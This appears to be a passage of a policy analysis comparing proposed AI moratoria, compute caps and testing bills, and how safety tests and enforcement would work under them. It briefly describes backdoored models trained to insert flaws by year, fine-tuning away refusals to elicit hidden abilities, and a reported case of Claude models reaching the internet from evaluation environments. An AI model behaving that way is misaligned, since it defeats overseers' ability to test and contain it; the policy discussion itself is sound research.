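A site qualifies as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers, both of which are typical of AI computing. The second test is much easier to apply because an inspector can check it without knowing what the computers are doing. It would also cover some facilities that run climate simulations and have little to do with AI.

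Labs could keep using their existing data centres, but the hardware would limit them. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as "upgrading". If it does, the country's supply of AI computing would stop growing almost at once, and labs would have to divide a fixed supply among training, customers and research. They could still get more out of each chip by inventing better algorithms, and would have a stronger incentive to do so.

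The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured federal review of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI, shared the industry's wealth with the public, and kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Because only new legislation could lift the halt, it is close to a permanent ban. If Congress could not agree on how to share the wealth from AI, for example, construction would stay halted even if everyone considered the models safe.

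The bill sets no fine or prison term. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. Being refused permits is a real threat to a company that wants to build more data centres, but the penalties are mild compared with those in the superintelligence bills.

The bill's most aggressive provision would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and deploying models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those Congress has to pass. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would initially cover most of the world, including US allies.

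### An international limit on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and permit runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring.

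The cap is a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 8 × 10¹² = 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the cap. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to post-training, because otherwise a developer could keep improving a strong existing model with reinforcement learning.

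The draft agreement would also require members to ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, such as work on more efficient training methods, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal, since it would make some ideas illegal to pursue even on a small computer. Members would need this ban because more efficient algorithms would weaken the compute cap. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 10²⁵, and members would have to keep lowering the cap to limit AI to the same capabilities.

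Existing AI applications could stay in use. The draft sets no end date for the halt, which would last until developers could proceed without catastrophic risk. That might take decades. Each government would enforce the rules at home, and members could take protective action against a country whose AI project threatened the others.

No government has adopted the agreement, and the paper proposing it acknowledges that the political will does not exist. Unlike the national bills, however, it would not halt companies in one country while those in another continued.

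### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

Casar's "skinny bill" would limit only recursive self-improvement. He has not published a text, a definition or a penalty. Representative Ro Khanna of California has described a similar plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Khanna is another politician who uses "pause" and "ban" loosely. On 12 September he wrote that "we must pause" such AI and said in a video the same day that "we need to stop, ban" it (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

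The effect of both plans depends on how the law distinguishes AI that helps researchers from AI that does the research itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organization RAND in October (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI already writes most new code at several frontier labs. But no system that a lab has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A law that forbids only AI that builds its successor without people would therefore not stop anything a company admits to doing today, while a law that forbids AI that speeds up AI research would prohibit routine work at those labs.

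In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes "weak recursion", where a technology is an important input to its own production, from a stronger kind. He thinks letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea, and he supports laws to prevent it worldwide. But he fears a broader ban, and worries that fear of losing control is turning into opposition to any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field. The distinction is useful, though his employer would gain from a narrow law.

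A regulator might choose a middle option and cap the share of research that AI may do. That would be hard to enforce at present. Sarma and colleagues found that labs don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

The British draft has the most workable definition so far. It would prohibit work aimed at letting AI do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The draft would allow an engineer to ask a model to code an experiment she designed, but it would prohibit a lab from letting agents choose and run their own experiments overnight.

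The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its rule on precursor skills, but it has no such wording for the approval of research. This loophole might let an employee make two hundred AI-written plans legal just by clicking "approve" on each one. Casar could borrow the British definition and add the same wording for research approval.

### Federal testing as a condition of release

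The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would not stop anyone from developing AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it in September 2025, a year before the Sanders bill. Hawley's bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a hundred times MIRI's cap.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Developers who did not comply could not deploy their systems, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford, but the bill sets no maximum.

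The tests would check for signs that a system might deceive its operators or escape their control, and would use attacks at least as strong as those of real criminals. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could legally release a model that did terribly. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and give Congress recommendations, which could include licensing or nationalization.

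"Deploy" here also means only giving people access outside the developer's custody. A company could use a new model internally for months, including to build the next one, without breaking the deployment rule. It would still have to join the programme, because even starting a training run for such a system makes a company a covered developer. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

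S. 2938 is best understood as a way for the government to learn how dangerous frontier models are before deciding whether to restrict them. People who think the danger is already clear will find it too weak.

### Amodei's alternative to a pause

Amodei has proposed a law that would slow the most advanced companies without a general halt. In September he argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to catch up, a case he made in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The sequel of 30 November outlines legislation based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets them out in detail:

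- Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency, or an outside body it approves, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
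- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with capability, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

The waiting period is the part most like a moratorium, but it restricts only one use of a finished model. The company could still sell the model and train the next one with older tools. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, so the legally required wait would be four to six times as long.

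The waiting period limits how often a lab can produce a new generation of models. If each model helps build the next and training takes no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Real training takes weeks or months, so the actual number would be lower. The rule would prevent AI systems from producing new generations every few days, but it would have much less effect on a lab that already makes a major advance only two or three times a year. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

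In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states is the strongest, but it applies mainly to a pause by one country and much less to MIRI's agreement, which would also bind China. The findings in S. 4214 quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep any pause short, but they matter less if a rushed system might cause a catastrophe. The real disagreement is over Amodei's belief that safe development is possible. Supporters of a ban don't think a company should be the judge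 of that, especially one that would lose a lot of money by stopping.

Casar answered the same day on social media: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He repeated that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to his bill with Sanders. This is a little unfair, since Amodei was asking for laws, but Amodei had offered an outline rather than a bill, and Anthropic's record gives Casar some support. In October the company lobbied for a draft that would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and no other agency could order a halt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but told readers to judge the company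 by its lobbying.

Casar had given a fuller answer on China in a September interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). He argued that Chinese models currently train on American ones, so strong American rules, together with export controls, would slow China down too. This is plausible for companies that copy the leaders. The effect would weaken over a long pause, because Chinese labs would have time to learn to do without American models. The argument is also no reason to think they would stop.

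A strict regulator could use the powers in Amodei's outline to impose something close to a pause on a particular company. But when nobody knows whether a model is safe, his outline would let the company continue unless the authorities found a reason to intervene, while the pause in the Sanders bill would make it wait. The bipartisan Frontier Act would also let development continue by default, though the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one by one will fail, because scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. In the essay that Common Dreams describes, they warn that companies would continue dangerous work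 "with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, this is a serious problem for any law that lets development continue until a test finds danger.

### How the choice of target changes the result

| Proposal | Target | Trigger | What it would forbid | When it would end | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Capability | Ability to defeat state authorities; improvement in precursor skills | Developing or operating superintelligence; autonomous AI research | No end condition | Up to life in prison; fines up to 10% of turnover |
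| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Construction | AI use at scale, or over 20 megawatts with AI-type equipment | Building or upgrading data centres; many chip exports | When Congress passes the required laws and ends it expressly | Inspections and loss of permits; no fine |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Compute and research | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ in post-training | Larger training runs; research toward superintelligence | When development no longer carries catastrophic risk | National penalties; action by member states |
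| Casar's "skinny bill" | Use of AI to build AI | Not yet defined | Recursive self-improvement | When people have "better control" | Not announced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release | 10²⁶ operations | Release without taking part in federal tests | After seven years, unless renewed | At least $1 million a day |
| Amodei's outline | Use, with checks on training and release | Frontier capability; a large jump for the wait | Using a new model to improve its successor for 60 to 90 days | When the wait expires, unless an agency extends it | Orders to stop training, use or release |

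Suppose a lab discovers a much better training method and uses it, in a data centre it already owns, to make a very capable hacking model with only 5 × 10²³ operations. S. 4214 would not affect the lab, because the lab built no new data centre. S. 2938 would not apply either, because the model is far below its threshold. MIRI's agreement would allow a training run of that size under monitoring but would probably have banned the research behind it. The British bill would make the project a serious crime if the model can hack without human direction. Under Casar's bill, the answer might depend on whether a person or an AI discovered the method. Amodei's outline would let the authorities test the model and perhaps block it, if they considered the lab near the frontier.

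A weather-forecasting model might take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in a new data centre, yet be unable to hack, persuade people or do research. S. 4214 would stop the data centre, MIRI's agreement would forbid the training run, and S. 2938 would require federal tests before the model's release. The British bill and Casar's would not restrict the model, and Amodei's outline probably wouldn't either.

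Laws based on construction or compute can prohibit harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, though everyone can know in advance what is legal. A company knows whether it is building a data center, and it can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it. A law based on capability targets the danger directly, but a developer may not know whether a model is prohibited until it has trained and tested the model. A law based on use restricts ordinary customers least, but the forbidden use takes place inside the company, where a regulator sees only what the company records or what an on-site evaluator happens to notice.

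## Whether the prohibitions would cover safety tests themselves

If a developer has to test a model to find out whether a law prohibits that model, the law needs to keep the test legal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does so only partly. During its pause, a company could put questions to a large model it had already released, but could not fine-tune the model at all, even to study its dangers.

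No published account of the Act mentions an exemption for research, safety work or government-supervised testing. Del Schlangen's article in Reason follows the bill's wording most closely and doesn't mention one, and neither does the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate. An exemption could still exist, since a critic has little reason to point one out and a press release has little room for one. But the sponsors would have had a reason to publicise it, because they were collecting endorsements from AI company staff, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team whom the Los Angeles Times quotes. For now, the safest assumption is that the Act doesn't exempt safety tests.

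Whether safety tests are covered then depends on which actions each prohibition names. The pause would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above the compute threshold, or deploying one they had not yet released. The precursor ban has no threshold, and Schlangen paraphrases the banned actions as "develop, possess, fund, or deploy". For superintelligence itself, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing.

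Testing and evaluation are not among the forbidden acts. A safety test is illegal only when it involves one of those acts, but many of the most useful tests do.

### Five ordinary tasks

| Task | Under the pause, for a covered system | Under the precursor ban, for a system of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed set of questions on a finished model | Allowed if the model is public; unclear if it is unreleased ("deploy") | Allowed if the model has no listed trait; otherwise keeping it is forbidden ("possess") |
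| Fine-tuning a model for elicitation | Forbidden ("fine-tune") | Forbidden if a trait appears ("develop", "possess") |
| Retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour | Forbidden if read literally ("modify"), but probably allowed under the Department's supervision | Unclear, because the company has to "possess" the model while it works |
| Training a small model with a bad trait to study it | Allowed, because the model is below the threshold | Forbidden if the trait is on the list ("develop") |
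| Giving an outside evaluator access | Allowed if the model is public; unclear if it is unreleased ("deploy") | Forbidden if the model has a trait ("possess", "deploy") |

Asking a model questions doesn't modify it, so the pause's ban on modifying models doesn't apply. It is less clear whether testing an unreleased model counts as deploying it. Engineers usually use "deploy" to mean putting a model to work, which doesn't include testing it. But the precursor ban counts internal use as deployment, and a lab that runs a model for three weeks in a simulated computer network is arguably using it internally. Congress could settle this with one sentence in the definitions.

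Under the Act, a lab that found a precursor trait in a model would have to remove the trait or destroy the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was so good at cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. That would not have been enough under the Act, because Anthropic would still have possessed the model. No published account mentions a grace period, but a court might infer one, since the new Department of Artificial Intelligence could supervise the removal of a dangerous capability only if someone may hold the model in the meantime.

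#### Elicitation and retraining

Fine-tuning a model for elicitation uses very little computing. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of fine-tuning data, it takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold of 10²⁵. But the threshold applies to the total computing used for the system, so once a model has passed it, the pause covers any further fine-tuning, including for safety tests.

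Testers could still rewrite their prompts and allow the model many attempts, since neither changes the model. It is less clear whether they could give the model software tools, because the pause applies to an AI *system*, and adding a web browser and a way to run code arguably modifies the system.

Under the precursor ban, a model's legality may depend on whether hidden abilities count. Suppose a model refuses every request to write an attack program until testers fine-tune away its refusals, and then writes excellent ones. If only displayed abilities count, the testers have turned a legal model into an illegal one. If hidden abilities count too, the model was already illegal, and the testers may have had to break the pause to find out. The September summary's definition of superintelligence, which MeriTalk quotes, was the broader kind. It covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit"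 the relevant capabilities, and testers measure this when they use extra training to elicit abilities.

A literal reading of "modify" would forbid retraining that makes a model safer, but the sponsors can't have meant that. Tom's Guide reports that the Department could order a company to modify a system. A company that followed such an order would presumably be safe from prosecution.

However, the sponsors describe the pause as immediate, and a new department would take months to set up. Until then, no official could supervise or order a removal. A company that discovered a serious flaw in a public model could withdraw the model, which would be legal but expensive. Otherwise it would have to leave the flaw in place or risk breaking the law by fixing it.

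A removal is also hard to check, because a model may keep knowledge that it no longer reveals. Researchers therefore often fine-tune the model briefly on related material to see whether the ability comes back. If the Department approved the removal but not this extra fine-tuning, nobody could be confident that the removal had worked.

#### Deliberately bad models

Some researchers train a model to have a bad trait so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behavior. It would be very difficult to learn this by waiting for a deceptive model to arise by accident.

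The pause would not affect experiments on small models, but the precursor ban might make some of them crimes. The list of banned traits includes the capacity to deceive humans, and a researcher who trained a model to deceive for an experiment would have produced that trait on purpose. A lab that trained a deceptive model by accident could at least argue that it had not been reckless. A foundation or university that paid for the experiment might also be liable under the ban on funding.

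Independent researchers may face more personal risk than lab employees. Tom's Guide reports that the criminal penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals". A junior engineer at a lab is probably neither. Someone who does safety research alone at home appears to be an unaffiliated individual, and could go to prison for an experiment that would carry no personal penalty for the engineer.

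#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator might question a model remotely or receive a copy of it. If the model has a precursor trait, an evaluator with a copy clearly possesses a prohibited system. An evaluator with remote access probably doesn't, but the developer may be deploying the system externally by letting outsiders use it. If the Act defines deployment as Hawley's bill does, as access outside the developer's custody, a company that gave METR a copy of an unreleased model would break the pause.

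Foreign evaluators already have a less secure position. According to Persuasion, after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both. Without an exception, such a rule would also shut out foreign staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. A testing exemption in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not help them, because the restriction would come from a different law.

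Prosecutors might have little interest in charging a lab that was testing its models responsibly. Recklessness usually involves an unjustifiable risk, and a jury could decide that a careful safety test was justified. But this defence fits cases where the tester did not know how the model would turn out, and someone who fine-tunes a covered system during the pause does so knowingly. Lawyers for a company that could face dissolution would be unlikely to rely on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges.

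### What the Department of AI would add

The Act would restrict some tests, but it would also create a government tester with far more power than any outside evaluator has today. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes lifelong monitoring, which would include pretraining and internal use, when outsiders currently see very little.

Under the licensing system that would follow the pause, the Department could inspect a finished model before deciding whether to approve it. Even after approval, it could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide. Today, an outside evaluator who finds something alarming can usually only report it.

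It is less clear whether a company would need approval before using a model internally. Roll Call describes final approval as a condition of public release. If the approval rule instead uses the precursor ban's definition of deployment, the company's own engineers would also have to wait for approval. Labs would then have to finish the most thorough tests before a model gained access to company systems, possibly weeks or months earlier than they do now. If approval applies only to public release, a company could use a dangerous model internally during the inspection, although the Department could intervene if its monitoring revealed the danger.

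The sponsors promise "model review processes" but have not said publicly what score a model would need or who would design the tests. A good reason to leave these details to the Department is that tests go out of date within months, while Congress can take years to amend a law. But the quality of the testing would then depend almost entirely on the people who ran the Department.

Hawley's bill is more specific about testing. Its text, available on congress.wiki, provides for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations. In a blind evaluation, the developer might, for instance, not see the questions in advance, so it could not train the model to pass. The energy secretary's recommendation to Congress would be due within 360 days of enactment. Because the bill leaves development legal, fine-tuning would also remain legal without an exemption.

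The Department might also be able to run tests that the Act would forbid labs to run. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. If that presumption applied, a government scientist could hold a model with a precursor trait and fine-tune it for elicitation, even if its developer could not. This would allow the most thorough tests to continue, but the Department would need a lot of computing power and skilled staff, and many of the people with the right skills work at the labs.

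### Safety research under the other proposals

The British draft would interfere less with most tests because its central offence depends largely on whether the work is designed to improve a precursor skill. Asking a model questions doesn't improve its skills, and retraining it to be worse at hacking weakens one. The draft also has no American-style ban on possession, so a developer could keep a dangerous model for study or share it with an outside evaluator with less legal risk.

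Elicitation is harder to classify, because fine-tuning can reveal a skill the model already had, as a tester would say, and still leave the model better at hacking, as a prosecutor could point out. Deliberately training a small model to hack without human direction looks like a clearer violation. But a small model that merely lies about its work might not be covered, because the closest precursor skill in the draft is manipulating people into harmful acts.

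The draft's recklessness rule also gives companies a legal reason to test. A company could use a thorough record of tests to show that it had considered the risk, though it would still need to show that going ahead was reasonable.

The British restriction on autonomous AI research might affect safety work more than its drafters expect, because alignment research is a kind of AI research. If a lab let AI agents choose and run their own experiments on how to make models honest, those agents could have the "material autonomy" that the draft forbids. The American trait about automating AI research raises the same problem. Supporters of a strict rule might accept this, because an AI system that can do alignment research by itself can probably do other AI research too.

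The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty are far above what ordinary elicitation needs. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the treaty's post-training limit of 10²³. The more important restriction is the ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence. A better elicitation method gets more capability out of an existing model, and companies want the same from a better post-training method. The treaty's administrators would have to decide whether a given project was research on elicitation or on post-training.

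The data centre moratorium would not prohibit any test. Under Amodei's outline, a company could keep testing and retraining its new model during the waiting period. A difficult case would be a lab using the new model to test its successor for safety, since finding the successor's faults is part of improving it.

### How wide should an exemption be?

Critics of a wide exemption worry that capability research would continue under another name. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports their concern. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A lab with permission to do "safety research" could have done much of that work in good faith during a pause.

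Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's case, Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments run by third parties. A blanket exemption for outside evaluation would have protected the activity that led to those incidents. This supports strict security rules for tests, but not a ban on them, because the companies and the public also learned from the incidents what the models could do.

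The harm from a narrow exemption depends on how the moratorium ends. The Act's pause could end without any test result, but the Department might write worse rules if it had to rely on experiments from before the pause. The harm would be greater under MIRI's treaty, because a temporary halt might accidentally become permanent if the treaty stopped the research that could show development was safe to resume.

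People's views on exemptions tend to depend on whether they think alignment is achievable. The essay in Persuasion argues that AI capabilities are "drastically outpacing" research into understanding and controlling AI, and that there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling systems much smarter than people. If the main problem is that safety research is behind, a pause should protect that research so that it can catch up. But protecting it achieves little if no solution is coming, so a narrow exemption would do little harm. Both views are compatible with the international ban the essay calls for, but a legislator drafting an exemption has to choose between them.

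As a compromise, a law could exempt specific acts instead of research with a particular purpose, because inspectors can check what a lab did but can't easily tell why. For example, it could let a lab fine-tune a copy of a covered model on isolated computers if the lab used the copy for nothing else, reported the results to the regulator and then deleted the copy.

A limit on extra training would help. A limit of 10²⁰ operations would let a tester fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 million tokens. That is plenty for most elicitation but only about a hundred-thousandth of what a lab would use to pretrain the model. A limit would not be enough alone, because a little training can make a model much better at a particular skill. Even if the lab deleted the fine-tuned copy, it would keep the training data and what it had learned about the method, and could use both once the pause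 ended.

The ban on possession needs a different solution, since a lab may not know that a model has a precursor trait until the test is over. The law could give the lab 30 days to report the trait and let it keep the model in isolation during that time, so that finding the trait would not immediately make the lab guilty of an offence. Sanders and Casar could add this rule, and an exemption for elicitation, when they reintroduce their bill.

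## How a moratorium could be enforced, and where enforcement is weak

A regulator enforcing a moratorium would need to know who is training large models and what those models can do. Finding out who is training them is easier, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin at training runs of 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many labs bought in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run at the threshold therefore takes 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. A company with 10,000 H100s would need 29 days. The chips would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost $14 million to $21 million.

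That is small by 2026 standards. The biggest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts and are visible from space, but plenty of ordinary data centres draw 14 megawatts, and many companies could afford $20 million. The Act's regulator would therefore have to watch far more organisations than the few labs people usually have in mind.

### What a regulator could observe

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and undeclared data centres, grouped by how much cooperation each needs. A foreign government needs permission to inspect a site, but not to study satellite images, energy use or customs data. Other methods work only if governments first regulate the chips themselves, for example by requiring them to report their location. A national regulator has an easier job because it can compel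 domestic companies to admit inspectors.

Enforcement could start with chip sales, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. A government could require sellers to register every buyer, but the register would miss chips sold before it began and would become less accurate as owners resold or moved them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that governments track chips poorly today, and even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run at the Act's threshold about once a month.

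Electricity records can help a regulator find data centres but are much less useful for working out what happens inside them, because a site that trains models may use about as much power as one that runs them for customers. The records are probably best used to decide where to send inspectors.

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They usually don't look at what a customer computes, and many customers would object if they did. A provider could still flag anyone who rents 10,000 chips for a month. Rental records are less reliable as independent evidence when the same company owns the cloud provider and the AI lab, as Google does.

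A law can also require companies to report their own training runs. The European Union already does this at 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the American bill. Self-reporting depends on companies being honest, but a prosecutor may find it much easier to prove that a company lied on a form than that its model has a forbidden capability.

Inspectors could check these reports by comparing the work a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. This requires very accurate accounting. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the company can account for 90% of them, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁵ still exceed the threshold. At a site ten times as large, the company would have to account for more than 99%.

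Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters don't record, such as the purpose of an experiment. A frontier project involves many people, and some AI employees are willing to speak. Common Dreams reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon and other insiders had publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. But employees can report only what they know, and they may not come forward until a model is finished. Whistleblowing is also much more dangerous in some countries than in others, which is a serious problem for a treaty.

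Verification researchers tend to recommend combining several methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually check compliance through six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested, so a moratorium that began next year would have to rely mostly on paperwork, inspections and people.

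#### How the draft treaty would combine these methods

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), mainly proposes to track chips and check how their owners use them. Inspectors can count chips, but models are much harder to inspect. Although researchers can sometimes connect a few of a model's parameters with particular inputs or outputs, they can't tell from the parameters what the model can do. An inspector who obtained a copy of a model would still have to test it.

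Under the treaty, owners would have to move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. Members would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were registered immediately. Checks on chip use would distinguish permitted training from runs above the treaty's cap. A member that suspected another of hiding something could request an inspection. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers.

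Gathering the chips at declared sites would solve much of the problem of accounting for them, because any large cluster elsewhere would be a violation, whatever it was doing. It would also be very disruptive, because universities and companies would have to give up direct control of expensive equipment. Rival governments would worry about spies among the inspectors.

The treaty's ban on certain research would be harder to verify, because a mathematician can work on a more efficient training method with a laptop, and her electricity use wouldn't reveal it. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large research programme but would probably miss a small one. MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they concede that new AI methods could make it less effective.

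### Why a compute threshold loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better network designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate works out to an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times across the interval.

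If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match an old 10²⁵-operation model with 10²⁵ ÷ *gᵗ* operations:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

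If efficiency triples each year, a run that took 10,000 H100s 29 days would take the same chips a little over three days two years later, or less than one day if efficiency grows sixfold each year. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than the top of Epoch's range, but Epoch's data end in 2023, before labs began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Epoch's estimate also measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they hack or do research.

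#### What yearly adjustments could fix

The yearly adjustment in the American bill could offset much of this. If efficiency tripled each year and the department's secretary cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, the rule would never be more than about three times too lenient. Without adjustment, it would be nine times too lenient after two years.

This works only if the secretary knows how fast efficiency is improving. Labs treat their best training methods as trade secrets, so public estimates may be out of date or too low. The secretary might need to demand the labs' records just to set the number.

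Lowering the threshold would also extend the moratorium to more organisations. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.5 million to $2.3 million, which many universities could afford. The moratorium would also begin to cover some models years after their developers had legally trained them. A hospital fine-tuning such a model in December might have to stop in January, unless the department made an exception for older models.

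It might eventually be better to measure something else. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on federal testing, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced AI system by rule. The new definition could include benchmark scores or other signs of capability, whereas a yearly update would only change one number. This power would also give the secretary much more discretion over who has to obey the law.

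#### Compute after pretraining, and models already released

Much of the recent progress has come from new techniques rather than larger training runs. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025. They attributed gains like this largely to new techniques, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning. The three wrote as leaders of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, and noted that the shift affects how governments should manage AI risk.

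The House bill's threshold appears to include reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer, which is not training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how much compute each uses to answer. It is also unclear how to count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another. The department could settle this by rule, but it would then have to examine how each developer obtained its data.

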